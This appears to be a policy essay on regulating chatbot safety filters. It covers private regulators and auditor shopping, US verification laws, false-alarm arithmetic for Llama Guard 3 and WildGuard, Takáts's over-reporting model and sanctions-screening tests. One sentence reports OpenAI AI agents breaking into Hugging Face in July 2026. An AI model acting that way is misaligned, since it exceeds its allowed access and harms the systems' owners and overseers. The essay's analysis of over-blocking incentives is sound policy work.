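- The regulators are independent of the companies that pay them.

The market for chatbot guardrails may be big enough, since there are many deployers. Switching is less certain, because many guardrails are bundled into a larger security suite or cloud service. *Both eyes open* (2023) models such a market formally, but assumes that the government can make every AI company work with a regulator.

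Measurement looks like the hardest condition to meet. A government can count car accidents because people report them. For banking, Hadfield and Clark suggest that the government could audit random samples of transactions to estimate how much money laundering each regulator's clients let through. But even an auditor often can't tell whether a transaction is laundering. Harmful chatbot messages may be easier to count because a reader can usually recognise one, but they are rare, so somebody still has to read a great many messages to find them.

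One example of a numerical target is a Chinese standard that Hadfield and Clark describe. It requires developers of generative AI services to keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it shouldn't. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. This limits both misses and false alarms, at least on the test. Hadfield and Clark note that the standard's effect on the quality and cost of the systems is unknown.

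### Shopping for leniency

If companies choose and pay their regulators, they may choose the most lenient. The standard example is credit rating agencies, private firms that grade bonds by the risk that the borrower won't repay. The bond's issuer usually pays for the grade. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro model competition between these agencies in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010).

In the model, a rating agency gets an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good and shows the issuer the rating it proposes. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. If it doesn't like the rating, it can go to another agency. An agency that rates a bad investment highly earns the fee right away but loses some reputation if the investment later defaults. Some investors see through inflated ratings, while others take them at face value.

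Bolton and colleagues find that two rating agencies can serve investors worse than one. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a good rating. When they extend the model to two periods, so that an agency's reputation depends on the business it stands to lose, a single agency is better under all the assumptions they consider.

Shopping for an auditor makes a pass less reliable even if every auditor is honest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bad filter has a 20% chance of passing an honest but imperfect audit. If the company can try several independent auditors and show only the best result, its chance of getting a pass rises to 36% with two auditors and 67% with five. The more competing auditors there are, the weaker a pass is as evidence for anyone who doesn't know about the failures.

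The model also relies on investors who take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues suggest that rules can create such investors by allowing fund managers to buy only well-rated investments. A manager under such a rule needs the rating whether or not it is accurate. A deployer that needs a certificate to satisfy a regulator is in much the same position. If the regulator accepts the certificate without checking it, nobody involved has much reason to care whether it is accurate.

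Competition doesn't always have this effect. In an earlier paper, Bolton and colleagues found that competition made banks more honest when advising investors on the banks' own products. One reason for the difference is that an issuer can buy ratings from several agencies and use them together, while the banks had to distinguish themselves from one another. A deployer choosing a main filter may be closer to those investors, while one choosing an auditor is closer to a bond issuer, so the objection applies more strongly to a market for verification than to the market for filters.

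For credit ratings, Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before they see the rating, which removes the agency's reason to inflate it. Issuers could still buy several ratings and hide the bad ones, so the proposal also requires disclosure of every rating an issuer requests. Because an agency that is paid whatever rating it gives may become careless, Bolton and colleagues also suggest that a public authority oversee the agencies' methods.

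Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might help companies cheat, and they discuss the credit rating agencies, which they argue had no proper regulator. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), an earlier version of the proposal, gives the history in more detail. Investors originally paid for ratings. In the 1970s the agencies began charging issuers instead, while American financial rules increasingly relied on ratings from a small group of approved agencies. The government protected these agencies from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings and did not oversee them directly. When it tried to discipline them after the 2008 financial crisis, so many rules depended on their ratings that it couldn't credibly threaten to withdraw approval.

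Clark and Hadfield concede that without strong oversight, private regulators may compete only by lowering their standards. There is some field evidence of this from ratings. They think a licensing system could do better because the government would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and because regulators would have an incentive to expose competitors who cheated. Fees would also fund part of the system, so it would depend less on public budgets.

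Their other warning comes from aviation, where the American authority had let Boeing's own staff do much of the safety certification before two 737 MAXs crashed in 2018 and 2019. Government inspectors had found years earlier that one official, responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work at manufacturers, reviewed the work of nine of them in a year. An independent private regulator would have removed some of the conflict of interest, but the government would still have had to check its work.

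*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* also gives a more hopeful example. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept audits of medical device makers from private auditors, and officials sometimes accompany the auditors to check their work. By August 2018 there were 14 auditing firms, and the number of participating manufacturers had grown from 222 to 2,711 in under two years. This shows that governments can organise a market for audits and supervise the auditors, but not that the devices became safer. The auditors also mainly check quality management procedures, which are easier to observe than a guardrail's misses.

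The reply to the leniency objection is therefore reasonable, but it works only if the government can measure the outcome and is willing to act on what it finds. If the government can't measure misses, it has the same problem as the deployer, and the licence is no better evidence of safety than a certificate. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their model can't make up for a lack of political will.

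### Independent verification organisations in law

Several American legislatures considered versions of this idea in 2025 and 2026, usually under the name "independent verification organisation". California's SB 813 is the most prominent, and it became much weaker on the way to enactment. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an earlier version would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over models that an approved private body had certified. That could have given developers strong incentives to get their models certified and to look for a lenient certifier.

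By June 2026 the bill had changed considerably. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a version in which a state commission would have published minimum standards for compliance and more demanding safety standards. The safety standards would have covered whether a system had "achieved and maintained" an appropriate level of risk, fairly close to the government-set outcomes that Hadfield and Clark want.

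The final law includes neither the legal protection nor the commission. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must, by January 1, 2028, develop criteria for designating verification organisations and procedures for suspending them. Companies don't have to hire a verification organisation. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive. Verifiers may accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, provided it doesn't depend on the result.

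That payment rule resembles part of what Bolton and colleagues recommend, but SB 813 doesn't require companies to disclose every assessment they commission. The verifiers' annual reports to the state cover their methods and funding but not each client's results. A company could apparently hire three verifiers and publicise only the most flattering report.

An Illinois law signed on July 6, 2026 requires large AI developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It doesn't cover the typical company that buys a chatbot filter. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law relies on a profession that doesn't exist yet. If only a few firms can do the work at first, developers will have fewer auditors to shop among, but the state will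 also find it harder to replace a bad one.

A federal proposal is closer to Hadfield and Clark's model. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire them for audits.

Other states have moved more cautiously. Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme, according to Fathom, a campaign group that sponsored California's SB 813. Virginia's General Assembly ordered only a study of whether to create such organisations and whether licensing them is feasible, with a report due by November 1, 2026.

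None of these steps solves the problem of measurement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

Independence can also be hard to arrange when the verifier needs the company's own products to do its work. The nonprofit evaluator METR investigated after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI processing used in the investigation.

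## Why rare harms and heavy penalties produce many false alarms

A heavier penalty for misses gives a deployer a reason to buy a better filter, but also a reason to lower the threshold on the filter it already has. Lowering the threshold costs nothing and reduces misses immediately. It also causes more false alarms, and there can be an enormous number of them when harmful messages are rare.

### One million conversations

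Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on the base rate (b), the false-alarm rate (f, the share of harmless conversations that the filter flags) and the miss rate (m, the share of harmful conversations that it lets through):

Precision = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The fraction is the number of harmful conversations the filter catches divided by the total number it flags, including harmless ones flagged by mistake.

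The table assumes one million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. It applies the error rates that *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured for two guardrails that anyone can download. Meta's Llama Guard 3 had a false-alarm rate of 4.8% and a miss rate of 34.5%. WildGuard's rates were 13.1% and 10.9%.

| | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 655 | 891 |
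| Harmful conversations missed | 345 | 109 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 47,952 | 130,869 |
| Precision | 1.3% | 0.7% |

If half the items were harmful, as in Hu's test, the same error rates would give a precision of about 93% for Llama Guard 3 and 87% for WildGuard. These figures are higher only because harmful items are more common. A deployer that reads such a test and expects nine in ten flags to be right will see far more false alarms than it expected if harmful items are rare in its own traffic.

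The base rate here is a plausible assumption. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The base rate would be higher for a filter that also screens for hate and sexual content, and it may be higher for a companion chatbot, which could attract more people in distress. If 1% of conversations were harmful, Llama Guard 3's precision would rise to about 12%.

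The error rates are less certain. Safety tests contain many harmless items that look harmful, while ordinary traffic contains many plainly harmless requests, such as for recipes or homework help, so the real false-alarm rate is probably well below 4.8%. But for half of Llama Guard 3's flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 1,500, or 0.07%. The miss rate could be higher or lower in ordinary use.

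A filter with low precision can still be useful. In this example, a conversation that Llama Guard 3 flags is about 13 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, and reading 48,607 conversations is much easier than reading a million. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Doctors still use such tests because they can follow a positive result with a better test before they operate.

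### Blocking a message and sending it for review

If the guardrail blocks whatever it flags, a false alarm leaves the user without an answer. In the example, Llama Guard 3 would refuse 47,952 harmless conversations to stop 655 harmful ones. If the guardrail sends flagged conversations to staff instead, the user may never notice, but the staff have to read them. At two minutes per conversation, reading those flagged by Llama Guard 3 would take about 1,600 hours, and reading those flagged by WildGuard would take about 4,400.

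Large deployers do some of both. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that automated systems flag accounts or conversations for violent content and trained staff then read them in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. Review only works if there are enough reviewers, because a correct flag that waits too long is not much better than a miss. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content.

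Each stage also has its own threshold, so a case can meet the first and fall short of a later one. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and OpenAI banned it, but didn't tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026 the user killed eight people, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police, as DW reported. A more sensitive filter wouldn't have helped, because the automated system had already detected the account.

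Police referrals also produce false alarms, and these can be worse than a refused answer. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article critical of OpenAI by the law firm Edelson, the company argued that too many referrals could cause "distress" to young people if officers turned up unannounced. A referral threshold applies to everyone whose chats look similar to an attacker's, and most of them will never hurt anybody, so this concern matters even though it sounds feeble after eight deaths.

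### Who wants which threshold

The best threshold depends on how many false alarms a person would accept to prevent one miss. If λ is that number, the total cost per conversation, counted in false alarms, is:

Cost = (1 − b)f + λbm

Hu uses the same formula to compare filters. In the example, switching from Llama Guard 3 to WildGuard prevents 236 misses and adds 82,917 false alarms, or about 351 for each miss prevented. WildGuard is the better choice only for someone who thinks a miss is more than about 351 times as bad as a false alarm. Using no filter is best if λ is below about 73, and blocking everything is best if λ is above about 8,000. The same method works for comparing two settings of one filter.

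A filter should flag a conversation if its probability of being harmful exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + λ), where λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If λ is 100, the threshold is about 1%. A filter may therefore have the right threshold even though most of what it flags is harmless, if misses are bad enough.

People disagree about the threshold because they bear different costs. In the earlier example, a deployer expects to pay $50 for each miss, while the miss does $1,000 of harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that each false alarm costs the deployer $0.50 in lost business and the refused user $1.50 in time and annoyance.

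| Whose costs | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | λ | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer, $50 expected penalty | $50 | $0.50 | 100 | Llama Guard 3 |
| Society as a whole | $1,000 | $2.00 | 500 | WildGuard |
| Deployer, $1,000 expected penalty | $1,000 | $0.50 | 2,000 | WildGuard |
| Deployer, $5,000 expected penalty | $5,000 | $0.50 | 10,000 | Block everything |

A deployer facing a $50 penalty picks a filter that misses too much. If the penalty is $5,000, it would rather block everything, which in practice probably means dropping a sensitive topic or a group of users. The false alarms would then cost society about $2 million, twice as much as having no filter.

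A $1,000 penalty equals the harm of a miss, but it makes the deployer care four times as much about misses, relative to false alarms, as society does, because the deployer pays for all the harm of a miss and only a quarter of the harm of a false alarm. WildGuard is still the right choice in both rows, but a deployer with a finely adjustable threshold would set it too low. To give the deployer society's λ of 500, the expected penalty would have to be $250, or the deployer would also have to pay for the users' share of the harm from false alarms.

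Without outside pressure, vendors would probably prefer a fairly high threshold for flagging content, because it keeps complaints down. They will offer a lower one if their customers face heavy penalties. Deployers can choose their own settings only if they know how the filter performs. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that teams without this information about tools for detecting child abuse images set thresholds wrongly and waste reviewers' time.

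Users disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable. Most never send a harmful message, so false alarms are the only errors they notice, while the parents of a teenager at risk may gladly accept many. Common Sense Media, a group that advocates for children online, tested ChatGPT's alerts to parents with 450 prompts and got two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputes the findings. Not every prompt necessarily called for an alert, and a teenager and a parent might set very different thresholds for sending one.

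Better technology can reduce both kinds of error, or reduce one without increasing the other. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new detector for images of child sexual abuse. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's first evaluation, the detector found nearly as many abuse images as before while sending 48% fewer images to reviewers, which roughly doubled precision. Context from earlier conversations also helps. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, so that ChatGPT can be more careful with users who have shown them without becoming more careful with everyone. In OpenAI's internal tests, the notes improved responses in risky cases, and users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with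 and without them.

Competition between vendors ought to produce this kind of progress. But a vendor can lower a threshold without spending the money and time needed to develop a better classifier.

### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

For decades, American authorities have fined banks that fail to report money laundering, but not banks that report innocent customers. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) presents the first formal model of how these one-sided penalties affect banks' reports. Its title refers to the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that people ignored him when a wolf came. The *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* published a version of the paper as Takáts (2011).

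The model follows a single money transfer:

1. The transfer is either lawful or money laundering, and neither the bank nor the government knows which.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it learns whether the transfer looks suspicious. This signal is right more often than not, but never certain.
3. The bank decides whether to file a suspicious activity report, which takes staff time. It can't file one without monitoring, because a report needs details.
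4. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the transfer looked, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If investigators prove laundering and the bank didn't report the transfer, the government fines the bank.

The government can't reconstruct afterwards what the bank saw, so it can't punish a bank for reporting without real suspicion. A short report also can't include everything the bank knows. The government can reliably learn from it only that the bank chose to report this transfer and not others.

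This invented example shows how the fine affects that choice. Of 1,000 transfers, 100 are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. So 180 transfers look suspicious, 90 of them laundering, and 820 look legitimate, 10 of them laundering. Monitoring costs $9 a transfer, a report costs $100, and investigators uncover one in ten cases of unreported laundering.

| Fine for each proven miss | What the bank does | Reports | Laundering found per 100 investigations |
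|---|---|---|---|
| Below $3,000 | Doesn't monitor | 0 | 10 |
| $3,000 to $82,000 | Reports suspicious transfers | 180 | 50 |
| Above $82,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 10 |

If the fine is low, paying it occasionally costs the bank less than monitoring, so investigators have to pick transfers at random. A higher fine makes monitoring worthwhile, and half of the bank's reports then identify real laundering.

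Above $82,000, the bank starts to worry about the 820 transfers that look fine. The chance that one of them is laundering and that investigators will prove it is 10/820 × 1/10, or one in 820. Multiplied by a fine of more than $82,000, that comes to more than the $100 cost of a report, so the bank reports the transfer to be safe. Investigators then receive a report on every transfer and are back to picking at random. Society is worse off than with no fine, because it gets no more prosecutions and has paid for the monitoring and 1,000 useless reports. (In the full model the government also adjusts how hard it investigates, but prosecutions still rise with the fine at first and then fall back.)

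Takáts's main remedy is to lower fines until banks report only what they find suspicious. Another is a safe harbour, a period in which the authorities promise not to fine banks that report well.

Lower fines aren't always enough. If monitoring is expensive compared with reporting, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor will also make it report everything. In the example, if monitoring cost $800 a transfer, the fine would have to be about $91,000 to make careful reporting cheaper than doing nothing, but above $82,000 the bank would rather report everything. Takáts therefore proposes that banks pay a fee for each report. A $50 fee would raise the $82,000 threshold to $123,000 and the $91,000 threshold only to about $92,000, so a fine of $100,000 would lead the bank to monitor and report carefully. The authorities could return the fees to the industry as a whole, since the fees are meant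 only to make each report cost something.

In the model, fines should also fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because a government that cares more will investigate harder and the bank is already more likely to be caught. If investigators uncovered one in five unreported cases instead of one in ten, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of $41,000. Legislators tend instead to raise the fine and the investigation budget together. A more accurate signal helps. If it were right 95% of the time, the bank would report selectively at fines up to $172,000.

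### How well the model fits the data

Takáts compares the model with American figures. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network's fines for failing to file suspicious activity reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 the agency worried that institutions were filing reports whether or not the activity was suspicious, to protect themselves from punishment.

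The figures are "consistent with" the model, as Takáts says, but they don't confirm it. They are a few annual totals for one country, with no comparison group of banks that escaped the higher fines. Prosecutors' priorities may have changed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which would affect prosecutions regardless of report quality. Takáts also has to assume that the amount of laundering, which nobody can measure well, stayed about the same. The figures are much better evidence that reports rose along with fines than that the extra reports made investigators less effective. Later Italian evidence partly conflicts with the model. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* that inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones.

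The model also simplifies the law. Takáts notes that authorities formally fine banks for lacking adequate procedures to detect and report suspicious activity, but in practice judge those procedures by what the bank failed to report. If supervisors judged the procedures themselves, a bank with good procedures could leave an unsuspicious transfer unreported with little fear of a fine.

### What this implies for guardrails

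Takáts's model is about reports to a government, so applying it to chatbots is an inference. It fits best where a guardrail's flag goes to somebody who has to act on it, such as a reviewer, a parent or the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. The company's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for standards that would make such reports easier to act on and reduce the burden on investigators. Takáts expected technology to make the problem of false alarms worse by making reports cheaper, and a guardrail can produce a flag for almost nothing.

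Crisis referrals could have the same problem. A deployer that fears lawsuits over missed suicidal messages might show a hotline number whenever a user sounds sad. It would rarely miss a suicidal user, and it could list many referrals in its annual report to California, but users might learn to ignore the message. Takáts makes this point about product warnings, which customers stop reading when firms warn them about everything.

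Over-blocking deprives users of harmless answers rather than diluting reports, but the incentive is the same. Heavy penalties for misses alone can encourage over-blocking. California's chatbot laws tend to do this because they have no penalty for false alarms comparable to the penalties for misses.

Users who keep getting refusals may leave, which gives deployers one reason for restraint, a bit like Takáts's reporting fee. Over-blocking is therefore most likely where the refused users bring in little money, or where the topic is a small part of their chatbot use. For example, a general-purpose chatbot can become much stricter about weapons or suicide without losing many customers.

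Some of OpenAI's recent changes are examples of broader blocking. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It was also working on stricter limits on information that could be misused for users it believes are under 18, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent. Historians and worried parents will get the same less detailed answers about past attacks as a potential attacker. That may well be the right choice, given the harm that a missed threat can cause. The changes followed intense public criticism, not a fine, so they aren't evidence about penalties. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter. It gave no baseline, as *OpenAI made over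 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out, so nobody outside the company can tell whether that is too many or too few.

One-sided penalties also weaken the case for buying a better filter. A vendor with a poor classifier can match a good one's miss rate by lowering its threshold, but it will then raise more false alarms. A deployer that worries only about misses has no reason to pay extra to avoid them. A rule that limits both errors would reward the better classifier. The Chinese standard that Hadfield and Clark describe limits both, and it caps refusals of acceptable questions at 5%. But the cap would have to be much tighter to protect ordinary users. In the example of one million conversations, a chatbot that just met both of the standard's limits would refuse 950 harmful requests and 49,950 harmless ones.

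## What the UK supervisor found when it tested banks' screening systems

A rule that limits misses only works if somebody can measure them. Misses are unusually easy to measure in sanctions screening, because governments publish the names that the software is supposed to catch. A supervisor can run names from the list through a bank's system and see which ones raise no alert. Banks learn little about what their systems miss from ordinary business, since most firms rarely or never find a customer who is really on the list.

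Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and other financial firms, began testing firms' screening systems in June 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine led to a huge increase in sanctions. Until then it had relied on meetings and documents. WorldECR's *UK* (2022) quotes a letter to a parliamentary committee in which the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, called that approach "resource-intensive and difficult to do at scale". The FCA told the committee that it wasn't aware of any material deficiencies in firms' sanctions systems, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA responds to Treasury Committee on responsibilities regarding financial sanctions* (2022), though Rathi's letter mentioned some weaknesses in how firms screened customers and real-time payments.

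By September 2023 the FCA had assessed more than 90 firms, and its testing had found some fairly basic faults. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023) reports that some firms' systems couldn't raise an alert for certain names on the official British list. Some firms couldn't give a reasonable justification for the gaps. A meeting with the compliance team would be unlikely to reveal this sort of fault, especially if the team doesn't know about it.

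The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms*, published on May 28, 2026, gives fuller results. It mentions more than 150 firms assessed since February 2022, but those assessments covered everything from staff training to how firms freeze accounts, and the screening tests were only one part. The FCA doesn't say how many of the 150 firms took a test, how it chose them, how many names it used or which vendors' products the firms were running.

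### How the test works

The FCA makes a file of test names, which in 2022 had about 100,000 entries, and sends it to the firm. The firm loads the file into its own screening system, as Luis Mora-Silva and Robert Dean of the accounting firm KPMG explain in a 2023 article for the trade association UK Finance. The system screens the names using the firm's own rules and thresholds. Because the FCA made the file, it can check the alerts against the right answers.

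Some of the sanctioned names appear exactly as on the official list, while others have small changes, such as a different spelling. The exact names mostly test whether the firm's list is complete and current and whether the software reads it properly. The altered names also test how different two spellings can be before the software stops matching them.

The test checks only whether the system raises an alert, so even a perfect score wouldn't stop an analyst from dismissing a correct one. The FCA describes a wholesale bank where analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped the required escalation, and the bank processed salary payments linked to sanctioned people's ships.

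### What the 90% and 75% count

In the tests with exact names, 90% of the alerts raised identified the right sanctioned party. With altered names, 75% did.

These look like detection rates, or recall, but the FCA describes them as shares of the alerts, which is precision and leaves out every sanctioned name that raised no alert. In this invented example, two systems each get 1,000 altered names and raise at most one alert per name:

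| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned names in the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alerts raised | 1,000 | 400 |
| Alerts that identify the right party | 750 | 300 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 75% | 75% |
| Detection rate | 75% | 30% |

System Y misses 700 names and still gets the same 75%.

The FCA may have worded this loosely. It gives the figures right after saying that firms were generally effective at identifying sanctioned parties, which is a statement about detection. But nobody outside the FCA can work out the detection rate from what it has published.

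AML Analytics' *Sanction screening system tests with AMLA®’s Sandbox* (2024), a page the company has since updated, says the FCA assessed screening systems at over 150 firms and found that they "missed one in four names containing minor variations". The page presents a share of alerts as a miss rate and applies it to the whole review. AML Analytics sells screening tests, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure.

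Even if the true detection rate is 75%, every firm might miss a quarter of the altered names, or most might do well while a few catch almost nothing. The FCA gives no breakdown by firm. It also gives no false-alarm rate for names that aren't on any list, so readers can't tell whether firms with good results got them from better matching or just from very low thresholds.

### Why a listed name can raise no alert

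Exact names should be easy to match, since the software only has to find an identical entry on its own list. Many of the faults the FCA found were mechanical.

Titles were one cause, because some systems removed them inconsistently or merged them into the name, and the extra words could pull the match score below the threshold. Real products use complicated scoring rules, but a simple one shows how this happens. Suppose the score is the number of matching characters divided by the length of the longer name, the sanctions list has an entry for an invented "General Viktor Malenko", and the bank has a customer called Viktor Malenko. The list entry has 22 characters including spaces, and 14 of them match, so the score is 64%. If the bank's threshold is 85%, the system raises no alert for the sanctioned customer. A spelling mistake would lower the score less than the title does. If the list instead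 had "Viktor Malenka", with one wrong letter and no title, the score would be 13 out of 14, or 93%, and the system would raise an alert.

Some systems excluded one-word names, or names containing digits, by default. A common one-word name matches many innocent customers, so excluding such names probably saves banks many false alarms. But a sanctioned person listed only under a one-word name then can't trigger an alert, whatever threshold the bank chooses. Long names could exceed the system's character limit, in which case the screening either failed without an alert or staff had to deal with the names by hand.

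The FCA also found that the sanctions lists vendors supplied had errors and omissions, which it traced to poor data and to transfers between systems, and that some updates were late or failed. A bank can't fix these problems by adjusting its threshold. If the mistake is in the vendor's master copy, all the vendor's customers may have the same gap, and a bank that checks with a competitor using the same vendor won't notice anything wrong.

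Fuzzy matching, which is meant to catch variant spellings, can also have hidden limits. The Payments Association's *Customer screening and the practical limits of fuzzy matching* describes a common setting that runs from 0%, for exact matches only, to 100%. One changed letter in a five-letter word is a 20% difference, so the setting has to be above 20% to catch it. One vendor confirmed during testing that its software, when set to 40%, applied fuzzy matching only to words of seven letters or more, so it would miss the changed letter even though a bank could reasonably expect that setting to catch it.

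Similar faults have let real payments through. The FCA describes a retail bank that processed payments after the government had sanctioned the person involved, because the bank's rules for phonetic matching and spelling variations were inadequate. Another bank's filter detected ships linked to a sanctioned person only if their names had a certain prefix or format, so payments that gave the names in a simpler form went through.

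### Banks that had to ask the vendor

In several cases, the firm had to rely on its vendor to explain why a category of names had raised no alert. The FCA also found that some firms did little to question or check the vendor's settings and updates, while others trusted the vendor's assurances too much or did too little testing themselves. Some firms or their vendors had decided to leave out whole categories of listed names, and some of these firms couldn't show that anyone had recently reviewed the decision or that senior managers had overseen it.

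The 2023 review had found much the same. Several firms didn't understand how the screening tools they had bought were calibrated or when the lists were updated. The FCA pointed out that these firms therefore couldn't tell whether they were using the right lists, missing names or raising too many false alarms. Some firms still treated a commercial screening system as a "panacea", with no further work required, even though older guidance in the FCA's handbook had already given this as an example of poor practice.

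This is good evidence that banks can own screening software for years without knowing what it misses, as the theory of credence goods would predict. It doesn't show that bought systems are worse than ones that banks build themselves, because the FCA hasn't published a comparison. It also doesn't show how common the problem is, since the FCA uses words like "some" and "several" rather than numbers.

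The best practice the supervisor describes takes a fair amount of work. Some firms tested their calibration periodically, asked the vendor to retest after changes to the lists or the matching logic, and investigated the cause of each mismatch. Good contracts set out how often the vendor must update its lists and what standard the data must meet. Without such a contract, a bank has weaker grounds for complaint against the vendor when the list is wrong.

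### Sweden and Finland

The Swedish supervisor, Finansinspektionen, published detection rates, which the British results lack. Its *In-depth analysis of banks' systems for sanctions screening* (2024) describes a test of 19 banks, all of which used screening systems from outside suppliers. Each bank ran 5,000 names from the UN and EU sanctions lists through a test version of its system, using the bank's own settings. Some banks had more than one system, and four did not screen payments automatically.

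| Share of listed names detected | Exact names | Altered names |
|---|---|---|
| Customer screening, average | 86.3% | 63.9% |
| Customer screening, median | 99.3% | 73.4% |
| Payment screening, average | 96.1% | 88.4% |
| Payment screening, median | 98.2% | 92.4% |

A single average obscures how much the systems varied. In customer screening, the median system caught nearly every exact name, but a few poor systems pulled the average 13 points lower. For altered names, the best system caught 96.1% and the worst 5.0%. No bank caught everything, even when the names were exact.

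Four of the worst banks in customer screening used the same system. They caught on average 55.5% of exact names and 27.8% of altered ones. This looks like a bad product, but the banks said the test was unfair. Their system could only screen people registered as customers, and the test file wasn't structured for this, since it didn't separate first and last names. Mora-Silva and Dean make a similar point about the British tests. In their experience, a low score usually comes from the way a firm ran the test and has an innocent explanation. (KPMG has clients who pay for help with this.)

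The objection is a reasonable criticism of the scores, but it doesn't rule out problems with the system. Finansinspektionen replied that a system carries specific risks if differences in structure between the bank's customer data and the official lists limit its screening. The banks may well catch more than 55.5% of exact names in practice, but it would take a better-designed test to find out.

Banks using the same system also got different results, which suggests that the bank's own settings matter as well as the product. Gibraltar's gambling regulator likewise found that the same technology gave "materially different results" depending on how firms configured it, according to AML Analytics' *Sanctions Screening Regulatory Requirements in 2026*. In Sweden, larger banks generally did better, possibly because they could afford more staff to look after their systems.

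The Swedish test also checked for false alarms with 200 names that weren't on any sanctions list. On average, customer screening flagged 4.9% of them and payment screening flagged 6.0%. One bank flagged 51.5% in customer screening because it ran the test with settings that also searched other lists.

Finland's supervisor, FIN-FSA, tested 17 banks and payment companies in 2025. Its *Thematic review concerning sanctions screening* (2026) reports that most detected exact names well, while four did poorly. With altered names, only seven companies got good results in customer screening and five in payment screening. Eight companies' systems detected names on Finland's national list poorly or not at all, although the test included only nine of those names.

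More than half of the Finnish companies had outsourced the maintenance of their screening systems, and they did worse on both exact and altered names. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that outsourcing leads to more misses. But the published summary gives no figures for the difference and doesn't adjust for company size. If small companies are more likely to outsource and also have fewer compliance staff, they might have done just as badly with in-house maintenance.

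### Did testing make the systems better?

The FCA says that results improved over the course of its programme, for both exact and altered names. It doesn't say by how much.

Testing probably explains some of the improvement. A firm that finds out its system ignores one-word names can change the setting that week, and when a vendor corrects its list, all its customers get the correction. The FCA also gives firms feedback and can bring in independent experts, restrict a firm's business or take enforcement action, so a bad result is hard to ignore. Even firms that haven't been tested have a reason to prepare, and Mora-Silva and Dean advise them to commission their own tests before the FCA tests them.

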